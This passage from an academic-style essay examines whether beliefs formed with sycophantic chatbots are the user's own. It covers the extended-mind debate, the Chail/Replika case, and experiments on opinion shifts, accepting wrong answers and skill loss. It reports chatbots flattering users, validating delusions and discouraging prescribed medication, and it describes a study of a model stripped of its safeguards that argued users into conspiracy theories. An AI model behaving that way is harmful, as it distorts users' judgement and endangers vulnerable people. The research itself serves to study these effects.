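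Sycophancy seems to make even the past-endorsement condition easier to meet, though newly generated answers normally fail it. When a sycophantic chatbot tells Nadia that the second shop would be profitable, it does so because she already thinks so. In a sense, her endorsement led to the text, as Otto's led to the address in his notebook. But Otto knows that he wrote the address, so rereading it doesn't make him surer of it. Nadia mistakes her own opinion for someone else's and treats it as additional evidence that she is right.

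Process reliabilism holds that knowledge requires a reliably formed belief, and a belief that Nadia forms by asking a chatbot that always agrees is only as reliable as the guess she brought to it. In Pritchard's Temp case, a helper adjusts the room to match Temp's thermometer. Nadia is more like someone whose thermometer shows whatever temperature she has just guessed. If she is right, the credit belongs to her guess. Cognitive integration also fails in one direction, because she can correct the chatbot but it does not correct her.

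Partial sycophancy is harder to classify. The half-sycophantic chatbot carries some information, and a user who knew how often it agreed with her whether or not she was right could give its agreement the small weight it deserves. But her sense of its reliability will mislead her, because it seems most trustworthy when it agrees with her. Carter's ownership condition also requires a respectable ground for trust, and the pleasure of having her opinion confirmed is not one. Sycophancy can therefore make a user's trust less calibrated, by raising it while lowering the reliability that would justify it.

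### Is memory any better?

A defender of the extended mind can reply that human memory is self-serving too. People often remember their part in a quarrel more kindly than the other person does. They also look for evidence that suits them. Batista and Griffiths cite research on internet searches in which people type phrases like "caffeine health risks" instead of asking about caffeine's effects in general, and do not notice that their wording is biased. We still count a flattering memory as part of its owner's mind, so by the parity principle, flattery alone should not exclude a chatbot.

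This reply is right that sycophancy alone cannot show that a chatbot is outside the mind, since a part of the mind need not be accurate. But it does not show that a sycophantic chatbot can give its user knowledge. A man who remembers behaving well in a quarrel only because the memory flatters him does not know that he behaved well, and a chatbot that flatters him in the same way gives him no better claim to know it.

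The chatbot's bias is also arguably worse than memory's. Memory keeps traces of what happened, and people regularly remember things they would rather forget, whereas a sycophantic reply need not contain anything unwelcome. The chatbot's bias also adds to the user's own. Everyone in the number puzzle had the usual human tendency to look for confirmation, but those who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot.

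People also consult a chatbot partly to get a point of view other than their own. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" and "fair". If the chatbot were part of the user's mind, its agreement would be her agreeing with herself, and it should not make her more confident. If it is an outside source, its agreement could count as evidence, but only to the extent that it would have disagreed if she were wrong.

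## How false beliefs can be built jointly with a chatbot

A chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user may also supply reasons for the mistaken belief, fill in details and suggest what to do about it. After some weeks, it can be hard to tell which parts of the belief came from the user and which from the chatbot. In a 2026 paper in *Philosophy & Technology*, Osler calls the results "distributed delusions", meaning false beliefs, memories and self-narratives that arise through interaction between a person and an AI system.

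In psychiatry, a delusion is a false belief that someone keeps despite clear evidence against it. Osler uses the word more loosely, to also include an inaccurate story that someone builds up with a chatbot about being the wronged partner in a break-up.

Either the chatbot or the user can introduce the error. LLM-Otto's chatbot does so when it adds an invented museum to his favourite places. When the user introduces the error, the chatbot affirms and builds on it. In Osler's example, a user writes that her mother is hiding a huge inheritance in a Swiss vault. The chatbot takes this as true and suggests talking to the mother, reading about Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. A fact-checker could catch the invented museum, but the advice about the inheritance would all be sensible if the vault existed.

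### The case of Jaswant Singh Chail

Osler's main example of a user who brought the false belief to the chatbot is Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He had a loaded crossbow and told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act. The judge reviewed the evidence in the *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023).

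Hilliard found that by that day, Chail believed his life's purpose was to avenge injustices such as the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops killed Indian civilians. He also believed that he was, or was becoming, a Sith Lord, one of the villains of *Star Wars*. He thought he could communicate through a chatbot with a being called Sarai, whom he would join after death.

Chail had created Sarai on 2 December with Replika, an app for making artificial companions. The replies in the court record are mixed:

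- 11 December: Chail said that he would probably die. The chatbot replied that it wanted to prevent this and that his purpose was to live.
- 13 December: he asked whether it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure. It said that it did not.
- 18 and 19 December: he asked whether its love was only programming. It called itself "a robot through and through", but the next day it said that their love was real.
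- 22 December: he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right.
- 24 December: he said that he would die the next day. It answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

Osler also quotes the chatbot as calling the plan "very wise". That line is not in the sentencing remarks, which include only extracts from the conversations.

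Osler suggests that in earlier times Chail might have worked out his ideas in a journal. He did also keep a journal, as a draft email, in which he described himself as delusional and asked who he thought he was. When he put much the same question to his chatbot, Sarai, it gave him the wrong answer. He also wrote that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai. A journal could store his plans and help him think about them, but it could not reassure him, profess to love him or agree that they would meet after death, as Sarai did.

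Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this explanation. The chatbot's replies, which a journal could not have given, seem to have mattered to him both when they encouraged him and when they did not.

Psychiatrists have long observed that people often don't act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler remarked that none of his patients who thought they were generals ever tried to behave like one. Osler speculates that the chatbot's validation helped turn Chail's beliefs into action. The dates count against this as the main explanation, because Chail conceived the plan in early 2021 and bought the crossbow on 9 November, about three weeks before he joined Replika. Hilliard also found that the idea of killing the Queen came before Chail's mental illness.

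The chatbot could still have strengthened an intention Chail already had. One psychiatrist thought he was psychotic and particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought he was not psychotic but agreed that the chatbot's supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions.

### A tool that seems to be a second witness

Osler argues that a chatbot functions both as a cognitive artefact, a tool that helps people store and develop their thoughts, and as a "quasi-Other", something they experience much as they would another person. People can experience a chatbot this way without believing that it is a person. Chail, for example, suspected that Sarai's love was a product of programming but kept asking for it.

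The second function matters because people use one another to check what is real. In Osler's example, someone who hears a ringing noise asks their partner whether they hear it too. Because the partner hears independently, a yes suggests that the noise probably comes from the room, and a no suggests that it may be tinnitus.

Suppose someone who has taken a hallucinogenic drug hears a knocking that isn't there and asks a chatbot what to do about it. A reply about how to answer the door safely would treat the knocking as real, and might make it seem more so. The chatbot's only information about the knocking is the user's report, so its reply adds no evidence that anyone is at the door, even if it feels like confirmation from a second witness.

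Removing sycophancy would not entirely solve this problem, because a chatbot would still have to accept most of what people tell it about their lives without checking. In the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, Osler says that AI systems lack the experience of the world to know when to go along with users and when to push back. This is convincing for the mother's inheritance, which might exist, but less so for Chail, since a claim to be a Sith assassin is implausible whoever makes it.

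Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, suggest that long use might also change a person's general sense of what is real and ordinary, even if she acquires no particular delusion. They call this "existential drift". Members of a conspiracy group can drift in a similar way, but they have a real community, while the chatbot user has only a partner with no perspective of its own and may still feel that she shares a world with someone. Most people also hear from many others, so the effect on them may be slight. Nielsen and Osler call their account of how drift happens speculative. It would also be difficult to test, because in one of the two forms they describe, the user does not notice the change and so could not report it.

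### Remembering with a partner

People also build memories together. Psychologists use the term "transactive memory" for how couples and other close groups rely on each other to remember. When a long-married couple talk about an old holiday, each adds details, and they may arrive at a memory that neither could have produced alone. Osler notes that they can correct each other, and that their agreement gives both a sense that this is how things were. But if both have the same false memory, talking about it can make them more confident of it. One partner may also mislead the other on purpose.

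A couple remembering a holiday can correct each other because both were there. If she remembers a storm on the last night, he may remember sitting outside until midnight. A chatbot was not there, so without other records it has only general knowledge and what she tells it. It can use general knowledge to catch some mistakes, such as a visit to a museum that had not yet opened, but not a mistake about the weather on one evening or about who started an argument.

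A chatbot with a memory feature may be a better check on a user's memory than a husband who tends to agree with her, since it can retrieve what she wrote at the time. If she complained about a hotel every night of her stay and now remembers it fondly, her old messages are better evidence than his agreement. But they contain only her side of things. If she described a quarrel to the chatbot while she was still angry and asks about it a year later, the stored account will probably confirm her version.

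### Shared process or mutual influence

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the chatbot only influenced the user. Osler grants that the argument keeps much of its practical importance even if one rejects distributed cognition. So a reader can fairly ask what the word "distributed" adds.

A user and a chatbot might build a false belief together through a loop in which each influences the other, rather than through one-way influence. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for such a loop in 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. They found the participants through media contacts and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Software classified 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion.

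The researchers then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones. In the table, strength and average influence are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The half-life is how many turns the recipient takes before the effect falls by half.

| Path of influence | Immediate strength | Half-life in turns | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
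| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest on average, since it tended to keep endorsing a delusion once it had started. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's consistency with its earlier replies did more to sustain delusions than sycophancy did. A statistical model with influence in both directions fitted the chat logs much better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

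An experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical, so the study could test only whether earlier messages help predict later ones. A worsening illness or a change of subject might explain part of the pattern. The participants had already come to harm, and at least ten of the 19 had mainly used GPT-4o, so the figures do not describe ordinary users or current models.

Even if the loop is real, it does not show that the delusion is distributed. Two people in a quarrel can make each other angrier, but each has their own anger. Osler says that calling a delusion distributed does not attribute human psychological abilities to the AI system, so presumably only the user is convinced of anything. It seems more accurate to say that the user holds the belief and only the work of elaborating it is distributed.

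The distributed account is still useful because it encourages researchers to study whole conversations, even when no single reply looks alarming. But researchers who talk only of influence can do the same, if they recognise that the person and the chatbot influence each other and that the effects accumulate. The distributed account does not seem to predict anything that an account of mutual influence does not.

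### What clinical cases can show about causes

Both accounts assume that the chatbot made some difference, which is hard to establish in a particular case. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably the first clinical case of its kind in a peer-reviewed journal. The patient, a young woman who had worked on language models, became convinced that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to find. According to the University of California, San Francisco, where doctors treated her, ChatGPT warned her that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy.

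She had no history of psychosis, but she had gone without sleep for several days, was taking prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists, describes three ways in which heavy chatbot use and psychosis could be related:

- Symptom: the illness causes the heavy use. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers do not cause the mania.
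- Trigger: the use brings on psychosis in someone who might never otherwise have had it.
- Aggravation: the use makes the illness worse, or makes it start sooner, in someone already susceptible.

Her case fits more than one of these. Her psychosis returned three months after she left hospital. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted the stimulants, and was still using chatbots. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

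*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a chat transcript from a man in his thirties who became manic after taking several recreational drugs. ChatGPT told him that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness" and played down the possibility of mania, though it also advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. The patient recovered after treatment that included medication, better sleep and a ban on ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much the ban helped.

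There is better evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment. It discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested he speak to a doctor. So a chatbot can sometimes push back when it should, even though its only information about the user is what he writes.

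Illness can also lead people to chatbots. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks of medication and was spending most evenings alone with an AI system. The conversations may have slowed his recovery, but he was socially withdrawn before treatment began, which may have made a chatbot more attractive.

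Nielsen and Osler argue that if chatbots could cause psychosis by themselves, we might expect far more cases, given how many people use them. This counts against a large effect on everyone, but a small effect or one limited to susceptible people would be easy to miss without systematic counts. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill anyway, so this figure alone doesn't show how many cases chatbots caused.

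*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. In October 2026, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues still described that evidence as mainly case reports, viewpoints and simulations. For their paper, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, they searched health records at an American medical centre to estimate how common chatbot-related psychosis is. Researchers can use records to measure how often chatbot use and psychosis occur together, but to find out whether one causes the other, they also need to compare chatbot users with similar patients who do not use chatbots.

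### Who is responsible, and who benefits

Calling a delusion distributed does not determine who is responsible for its consequences. Hilliard judged that Chail's responsibility was "still significant", because Chail had formed the plan and taken steps towards it before he became psychotic. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in hospital, with a further five years on licence. He reduced the terms for Chail's mental disorder and guilty plea, among other things, but made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement.

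A company can share responsibility for harm that it could have foreseen and prevented. Nielsen and Osler point out that companies choose a chatbot's tone, persona and memory, and that some of these choices encourage attachment because attached users come back. Families in the United States have sued Character Technologies and OpenAI over the deaths of teenagers who had used their chatbots intensively. None of these claims depends on the theory of distributed cognition, because someone who encourages a crime can share the blame for it without being part of the criminal's mind.

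The idea of scaffolding that harms its user fits this question better. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett argue that the ability to rely on outside support also makes people exploitable. They call scaffolding hostile if it changes the demands of a task in ways that undermine the interests of the person attempting it and serve someone else's. Their main example is the electronic gambling machine. A tool that is merely unreliable, such as a calendar that encourages mistaken inferences, is not hostile, because nobody gains from its faults.

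By this standard, LLM-Otto's invented museum is just a fault. If the company had inserted a sponsor's museum, the list would be hostile scaffolding. Chail's companion is harder to classify. Some of its replies were bad for him, but the company did not benefit from his arrest. If it gained, it was from his continued use of the app, which affection and agreement encourage. A casino makes its money from its customers' losses, whereas a delusion is at most a side effect of how a companion app makes money. The charge of hostility is stronger when an app keeps people talking who would be better off stopping.

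Companies can reply that users like agreeable chatbots. According to Nielsen and Osler, when OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable, many users complained that it was cold, and within weeks the company had made it friendlier again. But Timms and Spurrett define a user's interests as her actual ones, whether or not she recognises them, so she can like a chatbot that works against her interests, just as gamblers often like gambling machines.

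## What experiments show about users' judgement

Very few users come close to a delusion. Researchers studying less dramatic effects on everyone else's judgement have mainly looked at whether people forget which ideas came from the chatbot, drift towards its opinions, accept its mistakes, or lose skills. Some findings bear on whether a belief is the user's own, and others on whether it is likely to be true. A few show only that people make less effort, which need not be harmful, since multiplying on paper also takes less effort than multiplying in one's head.

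### Remembering whose idea it was

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. Each person produced 40 ideas of a few words each, half alone and half by copying from a chatbot's suggestions. They then wrote a sentence explaining each idea, again using the chatbot half the time. About a week later they saw their sentences again, mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had produced the idea and the wording on their own or with AI support.

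| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |

People did worst when the chatbot had supplied an idea and they had put it into their own words. They claimed more than 60% of these ideas as their own, so they did worse than chance. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants also credited the chatbot with helping to find more than a third of the ideas that they had thought of themselves and the chatbot had written up.

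In the memory test, people saw the sentence but not the original idea. Someone who recognised her own phrasing may have inferred that the idea was also hers, which would be right only when the wording and the idea had the same source. The researchers' statistical model fits this explanation fairly well, as it estimates that people remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised and guessed the source of the rest. But someone rereading an old document is in much the same position, because she sees the finished wording and has to work out where the idea came from.

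Forgetting the source of an argument can make a belief harder to correct, though it does not make the belief any less one's own. Dana could forget who taught her De Morgan's rule and still see why it holds. But if Ruth learns that her chatbot was unreliable about energy prices, she needs to know which of her reasons for a carbon tax came from it. If she mistakes the chatbot's argument for her own and the chatbot later praises it, she may think two sources agree when there is only one.

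In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided, and looked at how they felt about the essays soon afterwards. The ChatGPT group felt the least ownership of their essays, had trouble quoting from them and showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. The connectivity result is mainly evidence about effort, since people who write less of an essay have less to do.

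The two studies' findings can both be true, even though people claimed too much as their own in one and felt little ownership in the other. A person could feel that an essay is not really hers on the day she writes it, and still believe a week later that its main idea was hers. Zindulka and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but did not publicly name the AI as its author.

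### Writing with a slanted assistant

Even if a user remembers which words were hers, the chatbot may have changed her opinion while she was writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side when it suggested how to continue a sentence. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards the assistant's side.

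Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 people writing about disputed public issues, such as the death penalty. The writers' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice that its suggestions were slanted or had influenced them. The suggestions had more effect than similar points that people simply read, so taking part in the writing seems to add to the effect of seeing the arguments.

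This is some of the most direct evidence on ownership, because people cannot weigh an influence they have not noticed. The influence resembles the partial bypass that Schwengerer describes, in which something other than a person's reasoning helps to produce her belief. But the results could also arise if a writer read a suggestion, found it sensible and changed her mind for that reason, without noticing that every suggestion favoured the same side. She would then be reasoning competently about a biased selection of arguments.

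The researchers measured attitudes soon after people finished writing, so the shifts may have faded later. They also slanted the assistant deliberately, so the results show that an assistant can shift its user's opinions, but not how much any particular product does so.

### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

A chatbot's influence can be beneficial and can last much longer than a writing session. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, responding to that evidence, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with the chatbot. The arguments reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on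 average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

Esther Boissin, Costello and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 955 people to test whether belief had fallen because people regard AI systems as authorities. They told some participants that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced belief about as much in either case, which suggests that the arguments were the main cause.

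The same method also works for false claims. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 people talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when told to argue for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. The standard version had similar effects. Participants rated the chatbot more favourably when it argued for the theory. It promoted the theory much less persuasively when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, and a later conversation could reverse the increase in belief.

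Unlike slanted writing suggestions, the chatbot's arguments in these dialogues were open, so participants knew what it was trying to show and could object. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory after the chatbot answers her evidence has used her own reasoning and can explain why she changed her mind, so she has a good claim to own her new belief. But someone whom the chatbot talks into a conspiracy theory may have listened just as carefully and be just as ready to give reasons. Open argument helps to protect a person's ownership of a belief, but whether the belief is true depends on how reliable the source is.

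### Accepting wrong answers

Researchers can plant errors to test how well users detect an unreliable source. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

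In their first experiment, 359 people in a laboratory tried to solve seven such puzzles. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny.

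The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Someone who thought the ball cost 10 cents and then heard the same from the chatbot counts as having surrendered, even though she would have given that answer anyway. The scores are a better measure of harm. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Both of these scores include puzzles on which they did not consult it.

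These scores also show how accurate a chatbot must be before using it this way pays off. If people consult and follow it at the same rates however often it is right, and *p* is the share of its answers that are right, their average score is:

71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*)

This is higher than 45.8 whenever *p* is above about 0.36. A chatbot that was right half the time would raise the average score to about 51%, and one that was right 95% of the time would raise it to about 69%. People who accept answers too readily can therefore still do better with a chatbot than without one. But they are poor at catching its errors, so they are likely to do badly on the questions it gets wrong.

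Overall confidence was 77.0% among people with a chatbot and 65.3% among people without one, and it did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. Access to the chatbot raised confidence by about 12 percentage points but the average score by only about five.

In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted right answers slightly more often, so their trust was better calibrated rather than simply lower. However, they still accepted most of the wrong answers. Outside the laboratory, users often get no such feedback, as when Nadia throws away egg that was still good and doesn't find out.

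In an experiment with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered scores, but people with the limit followed wrong advice about as often as people without it (72.3% and 74.6%). Across the three experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more easily misled, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or did better on a short intelligence test were more resistant.

### Giving up "I don't know"

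In these puzzles, people had to choose between the chatbot's answer and their own. Often the best response is to leave a question open, as in Battaly's example of belief about life elsewhere in the universe. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot makes people less likely to do this. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

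In one experiment, people without AI advice declined to answer 44% of the time, while those who could ask for it declined only 3% of the time. In another experiment, when no money was at stake, access to advice lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while the average confidence rating rose from about 30 to about 76. When advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, they declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% when there was none.

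Financial incentives helped a little. In a third experiment, the researchers offered people 10 cents for each correct answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and reminded them of this before every question. With these incentives, people who could ask for advice did so less often. Their correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and their "I don't know" responses rose from 2% to 8%. People with the same incentives but no access to advice answered "I don't know" 41% of the time.

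Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain these results, because the tool was usually wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing this. Someone who has never seen a film, and whose chatbot has usually been right about other things, has some reason to accept its answer. The researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5 and two other leading models, which were often right about all but the hardest question. So it was not obviously foolish for participants to answer rather than decline. Their high confidence was a clearer mistake, since they had no good evidence that the chatbot would be right about details such as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

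These two sets of experiments bear mainly on reliability. The participants were free to choose whether to accept what they read, but they relied on a source without knowing what it was reliable about, which Carter's ownership condition requires a person to appreciate.

### Performance without the chatbot

In the experiments described so far, participants could use the chatbot throughout. To test whether using it affects people's own abilities, researchers have to take it away, as Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did in a randomised trial with about 1,000 students, published in 2025. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that students in the trial who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems but scored 17% lower on a later exam without it. Because the trial assigned access at random, it is strong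 evidence that the chatbot caused the difference, though it lasted only one semester.

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect on a much larger scale, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online platform for learning mathematics. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using chatbots to avoid work, they should have begun to spend less time on word problems than on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

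Over the next eleven quarters, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, but did not detectably change among fifth-graders. In placement tests, college students also began to answer word problems faster when unsupervised, but not when supervised. If they had become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too.

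Spending less time means less effort, which would be good if students learned just as much. To check whether they did, the researchers examined 6,698 answers to questions that the platform had assigned at random in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to those for a graph problem. This would lower a student's chance of being right from 60%, for example, to about 53%. In unsupervised tests the relative odds rose by 85%, presumably because students had help.

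The researchers did not observe whether any student used AI, and different students took the earlier and later tests. The estimated fall is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company behind ALEKS, though the result is unfavourable to its product. Even so, the contrast between supervised and unsupervised tests is hard to explain without AI use, and the result agrees with the randomised trial.

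Both studies concern students who may never have learned something properly. There is less evidence that using AI makes people lose skills they already have. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help detect growths in the bowel. When working without the system, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. The system also marks images rather than conversing, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

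A chatbot can also help people learn. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, comparing lessons from an AI tutor with classes built around active participation. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. But they took the tests right after the lessons, and their teachers had designed the tutor to guide them through problems step by step. The trial therefore shows what careful teaching with AI can achieve, not what can happen when students are free to ask for answers, as in the trial by Bastani and colleagues.

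Surveys give a more favourable picture of unrestricted use, but they are weaker evidence. *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking* (Yan, Fang and Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 421 Chinese undergraduates in which those who used AI more also rated their own critical thinking more highly. Students' reported ability to interpret, judge and act on AI feedback accounted for almost all of the link. This may be because better students use AI more, or because AI makes students think better of themselves. Self-ratings are an especially poor measure of critical thinking here because, in the experiments, access to a chatbot raised confidence even when it lowered accuracy.

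Yan and colleagues also describe a randomised study in which students who had ChatGPT's support wrote essays about as good as those of students with a human expert's support, but did much less to monitor and direct their own work. This doesn't matter if the purpose was only to produce an essay, but students who were supposed to learn to write one may have skipped the work that would have taught them.

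### Signs of harm in real conversations

Laboratory tasks leave out most of what people discuss with chatbots in private. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. On this definition, losing a skill is not always disempowering, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still use GPS to go where she wants.

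Transcripts rarely show what a user really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, if a chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, the potential for distorted beliefs is severe.

That was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. When the researchers included moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed potential for some kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or society. The figure was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

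Chatbots misled people by validating what they already believed, or by confidently claiming things nobody could know from a chat, such as what an absent partner was thinking. They rarely misled people by inventing things. Users usually sought the validation and built on it. In some conversations, people asked at every step what to say to a partner and sent the chatbot's messages word for word.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In about one conversation in 2,100, the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in about one in 5,600, the user had acted against their own values. Some people who had sent messages the chatbot wrote came back to say "it wasn't me", but most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs showed no regret.

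The people who regretted their messages disowned them on reflection, so the endorsement test from the case of Ruth and the carbon tax correctly counts those messages as not their own. But people who had come to believe in a conspiracy went on endorsing it, so the test would count the belief as theirs. A user's sense of ownership is therefore a better guide to messages she regrets than to beliefs she has been misled into holding.

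Similarly, among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. A company that relied on these ratings would learn about harms that users noticed, but unnoticed harms could raise its ratings.

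These figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings in more than 95% of cases, but the scale had only four levels, so many moderate cases could have been rated severe. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a decision later and never told the chatbot. The data also come from one company's product, and Sharma and McCain worked for that company.

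### How long researchers follow people

Most of these studies measured people during a single session or soon after it, and those that lasted longer had other gaps.

| Study | Time over which it followed the same people | What it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Zindulka and colleagues | About a week | Ownership |
| Jakesch and colleagues; Williams-Ceci and colleagues | One writing task | Ownership |
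| Costello and colleagues (2024) | Two months, after one conversation | Reliability |
| Shaw and Nave | One session | Reliability |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | One session | Reliability |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Four months, with only 18 people in the last session | Effort and felt ownership |
| Bastani and colleagues | One semester | Skill |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | Ten years of records, but from different students | Effort and skill |
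| Sharma and colleagues | One conversation | Ownership and reliability |

The lack of longer studies matters because the effects could grow or shrink with use. Someone who talks to a chatbot daily for a year may learn which subjects it is bad at, as people in the feedback experiment began to do within seven puzzles. Or she may stop checking because it has nearly always been right. Cognitive integration and belief offloading both take time to develop, so an hour-long experiment cannot show which is more likely.

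Chatbots also change while researchers study them. Sharma and colleagues found that, in more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around that time, but the people who gave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Following the same users for a year would help separate these explanations, particularly if some kept the old model while others moved to the new one.

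## Design norms that protect independent judgement

Developers must decide how a chatbot should behave before year-long studies are finished, because every version they release affects its users' judgement. What is known about ownership, reliability and sycophancy supports at least five norms.

| Norm | Threat it meets | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Answers do not depend on what the user hopes to hear | Sycophancy | Reliability |
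| Users can trace claims to their sources | Trust that rests on fluent writing | Calibrated trust and answerability |
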